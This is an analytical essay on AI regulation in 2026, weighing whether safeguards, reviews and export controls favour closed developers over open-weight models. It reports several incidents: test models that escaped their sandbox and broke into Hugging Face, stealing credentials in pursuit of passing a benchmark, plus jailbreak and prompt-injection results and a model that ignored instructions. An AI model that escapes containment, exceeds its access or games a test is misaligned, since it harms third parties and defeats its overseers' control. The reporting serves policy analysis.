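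The jailbreak concerned Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The company therefore lost the market for its most capable models but not its whole business.

On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a small group of US organisations. OpenAI confirmed the same day that it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk-analysis firm RANE, warned that such limits could slow US companies and help their Chinese rivals.

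The Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable 5 became publicly available again on 1 July, about 18 days after Anthropic switched it off.

A suspension can cost far more than the safeguards. If a model earned $10 million a day, an 18-day suspension would cost the developer $180 million, less whatever customers spent on its other models. The full $180 million is over 60 times the $2.86 million a year for red-teaming and safeguards engineers in the earlier example of two hosts. A closed developer therefore has a strong reason to invest in robustness, and a small developer might not survive a suspension.

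Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights even though the model's safeguards had failed in British and American government tests, and US officials had no power to recall them. Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards but was taken off the market because of a single gap in them.

The two cases differ because the leading US models were more capable than K3, and a failure in their safeguards could do more harm. Politics may also have played a part. The Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" during a dispute over military use of its models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggested that officials were less worried about the jailbreak than eager to punish the company. The suspension shows that a closed developer can lose its market over imperfect robustness, but one case is little evidence of how often this will happen.

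### The federal review and its exemption

On 4 August, the administration described the terms of its finished framework for voluntary reviews to a selected group of companies, but did not publish them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covered only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and did not clearly define either term. The framework also stated that nothing in it should restrict open models after release.

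The government review was expected to apply mainly to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Ramkumar's *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (2026). Meta and SpaceX might not have to take part, even with closed models. Chinese open models would also not have to undergo U.S. safety testing, according to a Bloomberg report recounted by the Chinese news site 观察者网 in *硅谷被告知，中国开放权重模型将无需接受美方安全测试* (2026).

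A review can delay a launch by a month, a delay that an open-weight rival does not face. During that month, the developer would have to keep the model in a high-security environment, log everyone who used it and limit its own employees' access. If a new model normally stays ahead of its rivals for 120 days, a 30-day delay uses up a quarter of its lead. The loss is smaller if the developer can prepare the launch during the review.

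Closed developers also had less freedom to decline the review than the word "voluntary" suggests. Just Security, a law and policy journal, pointed out that the June order created no mandatory licence and could not lawfully have created one without authority from Congress. Yet industry executives told Ramkumar that skipping the review would be risky, especially if safety concerns arose later. The Fable 5 suspension had shown them what the government could do under other powers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) therefore described the result as involuntary licensing, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reached a similar conclusion.

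The exemption for Chinese developers partly reflects the limits of US power. A voluntary system works for companies that want to stay on good terms with Washington, but Moonshot has little reason to cooperate. In *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), an AI policy adviser told Axios that the framework was never the right tool for Moonshot's Kimi K3. TechCentral.ie suggested that the exemption for American open-weight developers was likely meant to help the US compete with China.

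Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that some open-weight developers feared the exemption would hurt them, because customers might prefer a closed model that they saw as "government-approved". Nolan also reported that companies were unsure whether they could submit an open model at all. A bank that needs to justify its choice of model to a regulator might value such approval highly, so a review could burden a developer before launch but help it win customers afterwards.

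Secrecy made the problem worse because the administration had largely left smaller and open-source companies out of its briefings, so they could not prepare for rules that their biggest rivals had seen. In September, more than 25 organisations from the political left and right asked the White House to publish the framework (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). It was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

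The exemption may not last. Officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering adding open models, according to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026), published the next day. About a week later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a Wired report that the White House was preparing to include them once they reached frontier-level capability.

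A review before release is especially useful for open models, because it is the last chance to stop a dangerous one. But including open models in these reviews would not treat open and closed developers equally, because only closed developers could still be forced to withdraw a model after release.

### The July dispute over open weights

The exemption followed a public argument over whether the United States should restrict Chinese open models. On 20 July, three days after Moonshot unveiled K3, Axios reported that parts of the administration had repeatedly considered doing so. According to a summary by PPC Land, a marketing news site, the Commerce Department had considered adding Chinese AI companies to a trade blacklist, which would have effectively cut off unlicensed US access to them. It also says the White House had considered letting US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed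 the models' security and accepted liability for breaches.

Hosts could not have complied with the hosting rule, even though it did not look like a ban. A host can test K3 and put a guard model in front of it, but no host can guarantee that a model is secure. Even OpenAI and Anthropic could not promise that for their own models. A cautious host would therefore have dropped Chinese models altogether. Officials who worried about stifling innovation blocked all these plans, but Axios reported that the balance had since shifted towards restrictions.

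On 24 July, a group of companies published an open letter against restricting open models. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) reproduces the letter and lists more than 270 signatories as of 3 August, up from an initial 77. The signatories include Nvidia, Meta, Google, OpenAI, Hugging Face and Mistral.

The letter argues that open weights create competition among model developers, cloud companies, chip makers and application developers. It also argues that customers can adapt a model and move it to another host, so one provider cannot lock them in. This is plausible, because a business that dislikes its K3 host can take the same weights elsewhere, which a Claude customer cannot do without Anthropic's agreement.

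The claim about security is less certain. The signatories argue that defenders need models as capable as attackers' models, and that more researchers can find and fix weaknesses when the weights are public. They add that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. These arguments can hold for ordinary software flaws, which a defender can repair once someone finds them, but finding a weakness in an open model does not repair the copies people have already downloaded.

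The signatories had commercial interests too. Wider use of open models would increase sales of Nvidia's chips (Shepard, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*). Hosts such as Together AI and Databricks earn money from running models that other companies paid to train. These interests do not make the signatories' arguments wrong, just as selling closed models does not make Anthropic's wrong.

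David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House on AI, wrote that leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". An unnamed source had told Axios that every three to five months, leading labs or their allies brought the administration a proposal to ban open-source models. If true, this is serious evidence for his claim, but it does not identify the labs. OpenAI, a leading closed developer, signed the letter in favour of open weights.

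Anthropic, which did not sign, replied on 27 July under the name of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He denied that the company had ever advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wrote that stopping US businesses from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition but would not stop criminals, who are unlikely to be among the legitimate businesses it would restrict.

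Amodei accepted much of what the letter said about access and competition, but disagreed that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main example was biology. An attacker might use a capable model to turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years even in the best case. The letter's comparison with open-source software is weakest here, because vaccines are harder to distribute than software updates.

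Amodei asked for three measures instead of a ban: tighter chip controls, action against companies that train models on a rival's outputs on an industrial scale, and mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends).

### Whether mandatory testing would be neutral

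An open-weight developer can carry out a required safety test but may be unable to pass it. Suppose the government allows a release if an attacker using the model can complete no more than 10 of the 32 steps in the network attack that British and American testers simulated. A closed model capable of 28 steps might pass because its classifiers limit attackers to 5. K3, which completed 17 steps on average, would fail even if Moonshot added equally good classifiers, because an attacker could run a copy without them.

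The more capable model would then go on sale while the less capable one could not. That would help closed developers, but it could also be the safer result, because an attacker would accomplish more with K3 than with the guarded model. Whether it is safer depends on how well the classifiers resist attack. If skilled attackers could regularly get past them, a fair test would also have to count some of the closed model's full capability.

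Regulators could instead test every model without safeguards. Both models in the example would then fail, and closed developers would lose the benefit of their spending on robustness. A rule that requires developers to publish results but sets no pass mark would be easier on open-weight developers but would not stop a dangerous release. The choice of pass mark therefore affects competition more than the decision to require testing.

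Anthropic's earlier legislative proposal put less pressure on open release. In July 2025, the company proposed disclosure duties for frontier developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual spending on research, development and capital, according to PPC Land. An open-weight developer can disclose its safety practices as easily as a closed one. But the proposal's revenue threshold is a fifth of the $500 million the three states adopted. If compliance cost $5 million, a firm just above the proposal's threshold would spend about 5% of its revenue on it, compared with about 1% for a firm just above the states' threshold.

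Mandatory testing goes further, because it could prevent a release. Amodei spoke favourably of industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities, so most newcomers would pay nothing. The risk would fall on developers such as Moonshot, whose open models are close to the frontier and compete most directly with Anthropic's.

Critics doubt that such a system would stay narrow. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, which opposes government vetting in general, argues that standards industry develops through experience are less likely to end up protecting incumbents. The K3 example shows how a testing rule could keep the best open models off the market without a ban. The Techdirt posts make a similar accusation, but the example does not show that Anthropic intends this result.

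### What would show regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means that a regulator serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. A rule that benefits established companies is not enough to prove capture. For example, requiring airlines to maintain their engines keeps out companies that cannot afford mechanics, but passengers would still want the rule.

Comparing a rule with its alternatives is a better way to detect regulatory capture. Suppose mandatory testing prevents $2 billion of expected harm a year and costs customers $500 million in higher prices, much of which becomes profit for closed developers. The public is still $1.5 billion better off. Now suppose another version, which lets hosts meet some of the requirements on behalf of open-weight developers, prevents $1.9 billion of harm and costs customers $50 million. That leaves the public $1.85 billion better off. If closed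 developers knew this and persuaded the government to reject the second version, that would be good evidence of capture.

Judged this way, a ban on US businesses using Chinese models would look the most suspicious, because it would remove cheap competitors for American developers but leave criminals free to download the same weights. The ban could still address other concerns, such as hidden weaknesses in models that US companies rely on, but testing and restrictions on sensitive uses might address those with less harm to competition. Anthropic has publicly opposed such a ban, so supporting the charge would require evidence that it lobbied differently in private, or that another closed developer was behind the idea.

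Mandatory testing is harder to judge. It addresses a danger that exists no matter who developed the model, and Anthropic asked for its own models to be covered. Some details would be suspicious, such as a rule that accepts only safeguards on the developer's own servers when a host's safeguards would work as well, or a capability threshold just below rivals' models with no clear link to danger. It would also be suspicious if a company supported strict tests of open models but had fought equally strict tests of its own.

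The August framework gives mixed evidence. Officials discussed secret terms with the biggest companies and left most others out, which allowed for the kind of influence that critics fear. But the terms put the burden on closed developers and exempted their open rivals. Anthropic had asked for mandatory tests of both open and closed models and got voluntary tests of closed models only. 观察者网, citing US media, described this as a setback for Amodei.

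As Transformer points out, the company had also argued that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, and it then became the first to lose a model this way. A firm trying to protect itself through regulation is unlikely to have wanted that outcome, although firms can misjudge how officials will use a power.

Industry influence could also favor open models. The administration exempted them 11 days after Nvidia, Microsoft and dozens of other companies published their letter. The letter may not have caused the exemption, since officials had their own reasons to support American open models. But chip makers and hosts can capture a regulator just as model developers can, so exemptions need as much scrutiny as restrictions.

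### A safe harbour for open weights

A safe harbour is a rule that protects a company from penalties or lawsuits if it meets certain conditions. For open weights, it could replace duties that are impossible after release with ones that a developer can carry out beforehand. The developer might have to filter its training data, test the model with its safeguards removed and release it in stages. If it did so in good faith, it would not be liable if someone else later modified the model and misused it.

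The simpler August framework leaves open models alone after release, whether or not their developers took precautions, but does not protect the developers from lawsuits. The industry proposals that Amodei described would exempt models below a certain level of capability, which would also give their developers some certainty but no incentive to take precautions.

Certainty about liability can be very valuable to a small developer. Suppose an open-weight developer with annual revenue of $50 million faces a 1% chance of a $2 billion judgment over someone else's misuse of its model. The expected cost is $20 million, and a judgment would bankrupt the company. If it could qualify for a safe harbour by spending $3 million, or 6% of its revenue, on testing and data filtering, it could stay in business.

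The same $3 million would be 60% of the revenue of a developer earning $5 million, so a safe harbour for everyone would still favour larger firms. An exemption for models with little dangerous capability would solve most of this problem. A small developer with a highly capable model would need help with testing, perhaps from a government institute or hosts that want to offer the model.

A safe harbour could base its conditions on the zones proposed by Concordia AI and Z.ai. A developer would get full protection for a green model, and protection for a yellow model if it followed a staged release. It would get none for a red model, because allowing the release would defeat the purpose of the rule. The safe harbour would also have to specify who should be responsible when someone modifies a model and causes harm, which the framework leaves open.

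The safe harbour could also leave someone injured through a modified model with no one to sue, since the person who modified it may be anonymous or abroad. If its conditions were too easy to meet, it would protect careless developers as well. Lawmakers could require an outside test of the worst-case version of the model and withhold protection from any developer that concealed the results, but this would bring back some of the fixed costs that the safe harbour is meant to limit.

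### What export controls can reach

Export controls are a poor substitute for such rules because they depend on someone controlling access. Even when Anthropic controlled access in June, the controls were crude. An order aimed at foreigners cut off American customers as well as foreign specialists who used the models to defend computer networks. According to Chatham House, the European Union had been offered Mythos after weeks of negotiations and lost it days later.

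An export ban comes too late for published weights. Once K3 is on servers in dozens of countries, the US government cannot stop foreign users from sharing copies with each other. It could order American hosts and download sites to remove the model, but that would again mainly affect legitimate customers and the competition for their business.

Chip controls apply before anyone has trained the model. Amodei argues that China cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips, so denying it those chips would limit both its closed and open models. Chips are easier to control than files because they are physical and in limited supply, though smugglers still get some through. Chatham House is more sceptical and expects that restrictions on valuable technology, whether chips or models, will not fully prevent its spread.

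Chip controls also help Anthropic commercially, because they raise the cost of training for Moonshot and other Chinese rivals. The security argument for them is stronger than the one for banning the use of Chinese models, since they can limit what a hostile government builds in secret. But the controls apply whether a model is dangerous or harmless, so they would also affect a Chinese developer training an open model to translate medical leaflets.

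Amodei's proposal to stop distillation, in which rivals train on a closed model's outputs, would have similar effects. It would slow competitors that copy a leader's abilities cheaply. The companies that signed the July letter agreed that the law should deal with unlawful copying, but they warned against general restrictions on distillation, which many developers use legitimately. Enforcement is also difficult. Anthropic says that operators use large numbers of fake accounts, and that it often identifies the accounts only after they have collected a great deal of material. A developer that copies a model this way can publish the result, and banning the accounts later would not undo the release.

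## Whether the market shows the predicted advantage

If safeguards entrench closed frontier developers, buyers should pay more for a robust model than for an equally capable one that is easier to attack. Open-weight models should lose customers that need robustness, such as companies whose AI agents read strangers' emails. The closed developers' lead should also last, because rivals cannot match the spending behind it.

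Frontier developers still led open-weight models in late 2026, but open-weight models were gaining customers, and there was little sign that anyone paid extra for most safeguards. The lasting lead is weak evidence by itself that defense costs entrench frontier developers, because a lead that came entirely from better chips would last too.

### What customers have reason to pay for

Some safeguards protect the customer, while others protect third parties. The main threat to customers is agent hijacking, also called indirect prompt injection. According to CAISI, it can make an agent leak the user's data or run malicious code. Refusing to write a computer virus protects the people other than the user whom the virus would harm.

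Suppose a company's agent reads a million emails a year, and 100 of them contain hidden instructions to send customer records to a stranger. Each successful attack costs the company $20,000. If the agent follows the hidden instructions in 12% of those emails, the company loses $240,000 a year. With an agent that follows them in 1%, it loses $20,000, so it should be willing to pay up to $220,000 a year more for the second agent. The company gains nothing comparable from a model that refuses to help hackers, unless a court or its own customers would hold it responsible for what the model does.

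In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. Citing public reports, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) said the attacker had used an open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The banks could not have prevented this by buying a model with stricter refusals. Economists call such harm to third parties an externality, and markets usually spend too little on preventing it unless a law intervenes. The entrenchment argument can therefore rely on ordinary demand only for protection against hijacking, and depends on regulation for safeguards that protect third parties.

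### How open and closed models compare on hijacking

In 2025, agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as leading US models to follow malicious instructions, according to NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

The difference had narrowed by July 2026. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers gave agents instructions for four malicious tasks, hidden in emails, calendar events and documents. They chose the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks for each combination. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

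CAISI also used an automated system that kept searching for new attacks on each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the US closed models. This test covered only one malicious task and one hiding place, so the ranking of the models is more reliable than the size of the differences between them.

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 as a company would if it downloaded the weights and added no filter. The US models had the safeguards that ordinary customers get. A buyer who put a guard model in front of GLM-5.2 might therefore close part of the remaining gap.

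Open-weight models also differ widely from each other. The security company F5 publishes an index of resistance to common prompt injections and jailbreaks (higher is better). These are some of its results for July 2026.

| Model | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Closed | 93.08 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Open | 81.13 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | Open | 73.80 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 46.58 |

GLM-5.2 did badly here and well in CAISI's test of public hijacking attacks. The two results are compatible because F5 combines attacks that harm the customer with jailbreaks that may harm other people. A bank choosing a model for its email agent needs separate results for the first kind of attack.

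Not all closed models protect their users well either, as the gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 in Dziemian and colleagues' competition showed. A buyer who wants a model that resists hijacking has to compare specific models rather than rely on the weights being closed.

A model that ignores instructions also hurts the customer. The AI security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, repeatedly ignored instructions in its tests, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). A company whose coding agent ignores an order to leave the live database alone will pay for the damage itself, so it has a strong reason to prefer a model that follows instructions more reliably.

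The models differ more in how well they protect third parties. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it. In CAISI's tests, by contrast, GLM-5.2 refused most requests that stated a malicious purpose, even when testers added a public jailbreak, but it never refused any of ten exploit-building tasks. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than US models did.

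Closed developers' clearest advantage is thus in the kind of safety that customers have the least reason to buy. DeepSeek's poor results didn't keep buyers away in 2025, although NIST had measured weaknesses that affected customers directly. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that downloads of DeepSeek's models had grown by more than 1,000% since January. DeepSeek V3.1 received 97.5 million queries on OpenRouter in its first four weeks, about 25% more than a US open-weight model used for comparison. Many of those users were probably experimenting, so the figures are weak evidence about banks or hospitals.

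### The Hugging Face breach

Third-party safeguards can also make a product worse for paying customers. In July 2026, such safeguards led one American company to use a Chinese open-weight model in an emergency.

The emergency began while OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model turns software flaws into working attacks. One was GPT-5.6 Sol and the other was unreleased and almost certainly GPT-6, according to Foreign Policy's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026). OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally stop the models from attacking anything and relied instead on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access.

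The models found a flaw in the sandbox, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open-weight models and datasets. Sherman (2026) explains in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that they were looking for information that would help them pass OpenAI's test.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset exploited two weaknesses in the company's data-processing system and ran code on one of its machines. The agent then gained wider control, collected login credentials and moved into several internal computing clusters over a weekend. It carried out many thousands of actions from temporary environments that it kept replacing.

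Hugging Face's own AI monitoring detected the intrusion. The agent had accessed a limited set of internal datasets, but the company found no tampering with its public models and datasets.

The security team had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events to find out what the agent had done. The team first tried frontier models through their developers' commercial services. The analysis required submitting real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' guardrails couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker, so they blocked the requests.

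The team then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines and used it to reconstruct the timeline, identify the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours, while such work usually takes days. None of the attack data or credentials left the company's systems.

Hugging Face published its account on 16 July without knowing whose model had attacked it. OpenAI said on 21 July that its own models were responsible, according to a Reuters report in Carrier Management (2026).

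David Sacks used the case to argue that the United States only becomes less competitive when American models are limited on tasks that Chinese models handle. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said that defenders in the middle of an attack can't work with tools that refuse to examine malicious code or that flag their accounts. Forlini (2026) reports both reactions in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*.

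The breach counts against the entrenchment argument, since strong safeguards lost closed developers a customer when it most needed their models. But Hugging Face was an unusual customer. Its business depends on open-weight models, and it had the hardware and staff to run a large one at short notice. It also wanted to keep stolen credentials in-house, which would have favoured a downloaded model even if no guardrail had interfered. The company wrote that the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

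The breach is also poor evidence about attackers, because this attacker was a closed developer's system with its filters turned off for a test. Delangue pointed out that attackers don't respect guardrails, but an outside criminal would have had to get past those filters or use a weaker open-weight model.

Sherman instead concludes that if the United States had barred American companies from using Chinese models, Hugging Face would have had only the US models that had already refused the work. A capable enough American open-weight model could also have done the work, so the case supports having some good open-weight model available more than it supports having Chinese ones in particular.

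### Vetted access and who gets it

A developer can check who its customers are and relax its safeguards only for approved defenders. Reuters reporters Soni and Singh write that OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme after the breach. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, told them that developers should give different customers different capabilities instead of applying the same refusals to everyone.

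*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, explains that OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before they can use the models that are best at exploiting software flaws. Once registered, a hospital's security team can submit malicious code that an anonymous user cannot.

Registration works well for a company that knows it will need such a model, but many victims of an attack find out too late. If a breach cost a company $50,000 an hour and approval took two days, waiting would cost $2.4 million. Thomas Wolf, another of Hugging Face's founders, objected that defenders need powerful tools within hours or minutes of an attack.

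Delangue objected that the programmes serve "a few selected ones" when every defender needs capable models. Hugging Face's own admission took only days, but that doesn't settle whether he is right. The company is famous in the industry and OpenAI's own models had attacked it, so a web-hosting firm with ten employees might not be admitted as quickly.

Vetting may also favour established developers over new ones. If each check costs $500, vetting 10,000 organisations costs $5 million, which a company with billions in revenue can more easily afford than a new one. Customers also have a reason to stay with the developer that approved them, because switching means applying again. An industry body could reduce both problems by vetting each defender once for all developers. A new closed developer could then serve approved customers from its first day.

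Open-weight models limit closed developers' advantage, because a defender who is refused access to a closed model can download an open one. Even when Z.ai staged its release of GLM-5.3, it delayed the weights by only two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The model's licence lets anyone use and modify it.

Attackers got the same access. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, and never got past those on Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 are consistent with their findings. As open-weight models improve, the safeguards on closed models deny attackers fewer capabilities but still hinder defenders.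 Those safeguards remain useful as long as the best closed models can do things that GLM-5.3 can't.

### Who uses open-weight models

The House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party spent seven months investigating why American companies adopt Chinese models. In a November 2026 report, they concluded that businesses from start-ups to the Fortune 500 use these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and close to the best American systems in performance. The committees also found that the United States had no open-weight alternative that could compete on both price and performance.

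Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), one of its assistants handles about 80,000 interactions a day. Airbnb runs the models on servers in the United States and had paid no Chinese developer for them. In an April letter, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) quoted the company as saying it relied on Qwen because it was "fast and cheap".

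Airbnb chose an open-weight model for its assistant, even though the assistant reads messages from strangers all day and hijacking is a real risk. The company may have judged that an assistant with few powers could do little damage, or that it could add its own guard model.

The report can't show how common such choices are. The committees picked Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere (maker of the coding tool Cursor) as illustrations, and found much of the use of Chinese models hard to track. A business that chose a closed model because it was more robust would not have appeared among the examples.

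Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Fireworks, a company that hosts open-weight models, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day by August, twice the volume of OpenAI's service for developers at the end of March. OpenAI's volume probably grew between those dates, which would make the comparison too favorable to Fireworks.

A large share of tokens can also be a small share of revenue. Suppose open-weight models process 40 trillion tokens a day at $0.50 per million, and closed models process 20 trillion at $5 per million. Open-weight models would process two-thirds of the tokens but bring in only $20 million a day, while closed models would bring in $100 million, or 83% of the total. Closed developers could therefore still earn most of the revenue after losing most of the simple work.

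Low prices may not last either. The committees say that leading Chinese developers make heavy losses and depend on state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A company can keep using the weights it has already downloaded under the old terms, but may have to pay for the next version.

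Mark Montgomery, a security expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, says in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) that companies will always ignore security and safety to save money up front. If he is right, robustness brings closed developers little extra business unless a law requires it.

The committees want new laws, but their main proposals depend on a model's country of origin. They would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and build up American open-weight models. An American model with weak safeguards would then qualify for work from which a Chinese model with strong safeguards was barred. These rules would protect American developers, whether open or closed, without rewarding spending on safeguards.

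### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers usually measure the gap as a lag, the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that performs about as well. The table compares recent estimates.

| Source | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, internal tests | Models released January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
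| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Sebastian Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Overall | 93 days |
| Sebastian Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | Overall | 177 days |

The British estimates come from UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The lower figure of four months is for 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6. On longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released almost seven months before GLM-5.2 came out. UK AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence because it used fewer of them.

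*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the two later estimates of general ability. The October estimate comes from *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Barry wrote for the research group Epoch AI. The table shows that several methods put open-weight models roughly three to seven months behind in 2026. Because the sources use different tests, it doesn't show that the lag grew between July and October and then shrank by December. UK AISI's own figures, which are the most comparable, suggest that the gap in hacking ability had narrowed since 2025.

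A steady lag can still mean a growing difference in what the models can do. If the length of the tasks that the best models can complete doubles every eight months, a model six months behind can complete tasks about 59% as long as the frontier's. If it doubles every four months, a model with the same lag can complete tasks only 35% as long. A buyer who always needs the strongest model would then find open-weight models less and less adequate.

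Closed developers as a group have nevertheless kept their lead over open-weight models. UK AISI has tested hacking ability since 2023, and the most capable models have consistently been closed. But no single company looks secure, because companies within the leading group often change places. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's index of general ability, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with Claude Fable 5.1, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. By 11 November, Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record.

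### What the higher price buys

Closed models usually cost more. UK AISI compared the prices of models with similar hacking ability, counting only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

| Open-weight model | Cost per task | Closed model | Cost per task | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | $6.12 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | 2.5 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 | Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | 45 |

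Comparing the prices of equally capable models is a good way to look for a premium on robustness. If customers knew that GLM-5.2 was as capable as Opus 4.6 and cheaper, but still bought Opus 4.6 in large numbers, they would have to value something besides its ability. But advertised prices don't show how many customers paid for Opus 4.6 after GLM-5.2 appeared.

Even though the models match in hacking, a company may pay more for a closed model because it writes better software, comes with customer support or is already part of the company's systems. On PortBench, a CAISI test of translating programs between programming languages, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, against 60.7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 78% for GPT-5.5. Customers with hard programming work therefore have a reason unrelated to safety to pay for a closed model. Customers with science questions may have no reason to pay for one, since GLM-5.2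 scored 91.4% on graduate-level science questions and Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%.

Open-weight models have not always been cheaper to use. In NIST's 2025 tests, one US model cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance. More businesses may have switched because of the recent shift in prices than because of any change in safety.

Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, offers a similar trade-off without the concerns about Chinese models. It passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's own coding test, against 85% for Claude Opus 5.5, at a tenth of the cost, according to The Rundown AI. If an attempt costs $1 with Ergo and $10 with Opus, each success costs about $1.54 with Ergo and $11.76 with Opus. Ergo is the better buy if failures are easy to notice and retry, but a customer may do better with Opus if an unnoticed failure could bring down a payment system.

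The prices are consistent with buyers paying more for ability, but part of that premium could be for robustness. To separate the effects of ability and robustness, a researcher would need sales data for two models that perform about equally but differ in how easily attackers can hijack them.

### Computing, data and talent

Closed developers would probably lead even if nobody cared about safeguards, because they have far more computing power. In a securities filing on 2 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, according to CAISI. Z.ai has since raised about $4 billion in a share sale, but that is less than 0.5% of Anthropic's commitments.

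China's chip shortage makes the difference larger. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. Epoch AI also estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, had about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee.

More computing power helps a developer train larger models, run more experiments and serve more customers. A shortage of it explains the lag of Chinese developers better than the lag of open-weight developers, since a Chinese company that kept its weights secret would face the same shortage. Amazon has enormous data centres, yet its model Ergo was further behind the frontier than Kimi K3.1 Pro. Computing power is evidently not enough unless a developer also chooses to spend it on the strongest possible model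 and has the skill to do so.

Any advantage in data is harder to measure. Closed developers have their users' interaction logs, but a company that adapts downloaded models, such as Anysphere, can keep the data its own users produce. Developers can also buy data, and the House committees found that American firms were helping to supply training data for Chinese models.

Talent seems less concentrated than computing power. Researchers from Tsinghua University in Beijing founded Z.ai in 2019, and seven years later it had an open-weight model a few months behind the leading American models, on a tiny fraction of their developers' revenue. That would be hard without excellent engineers, though it might also have been hard without copying.

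### How distillation narrows the gap

Distillation, or training on a rival model's answers, gives a developer examples of abilities that it would otherwise need expensive experiments to discover. Suppose the leader spends $500 million finding out how to train a model to repair large programs. If a follower can learn most of this from $5 million worth of answers, it can sell the same ability for much less.

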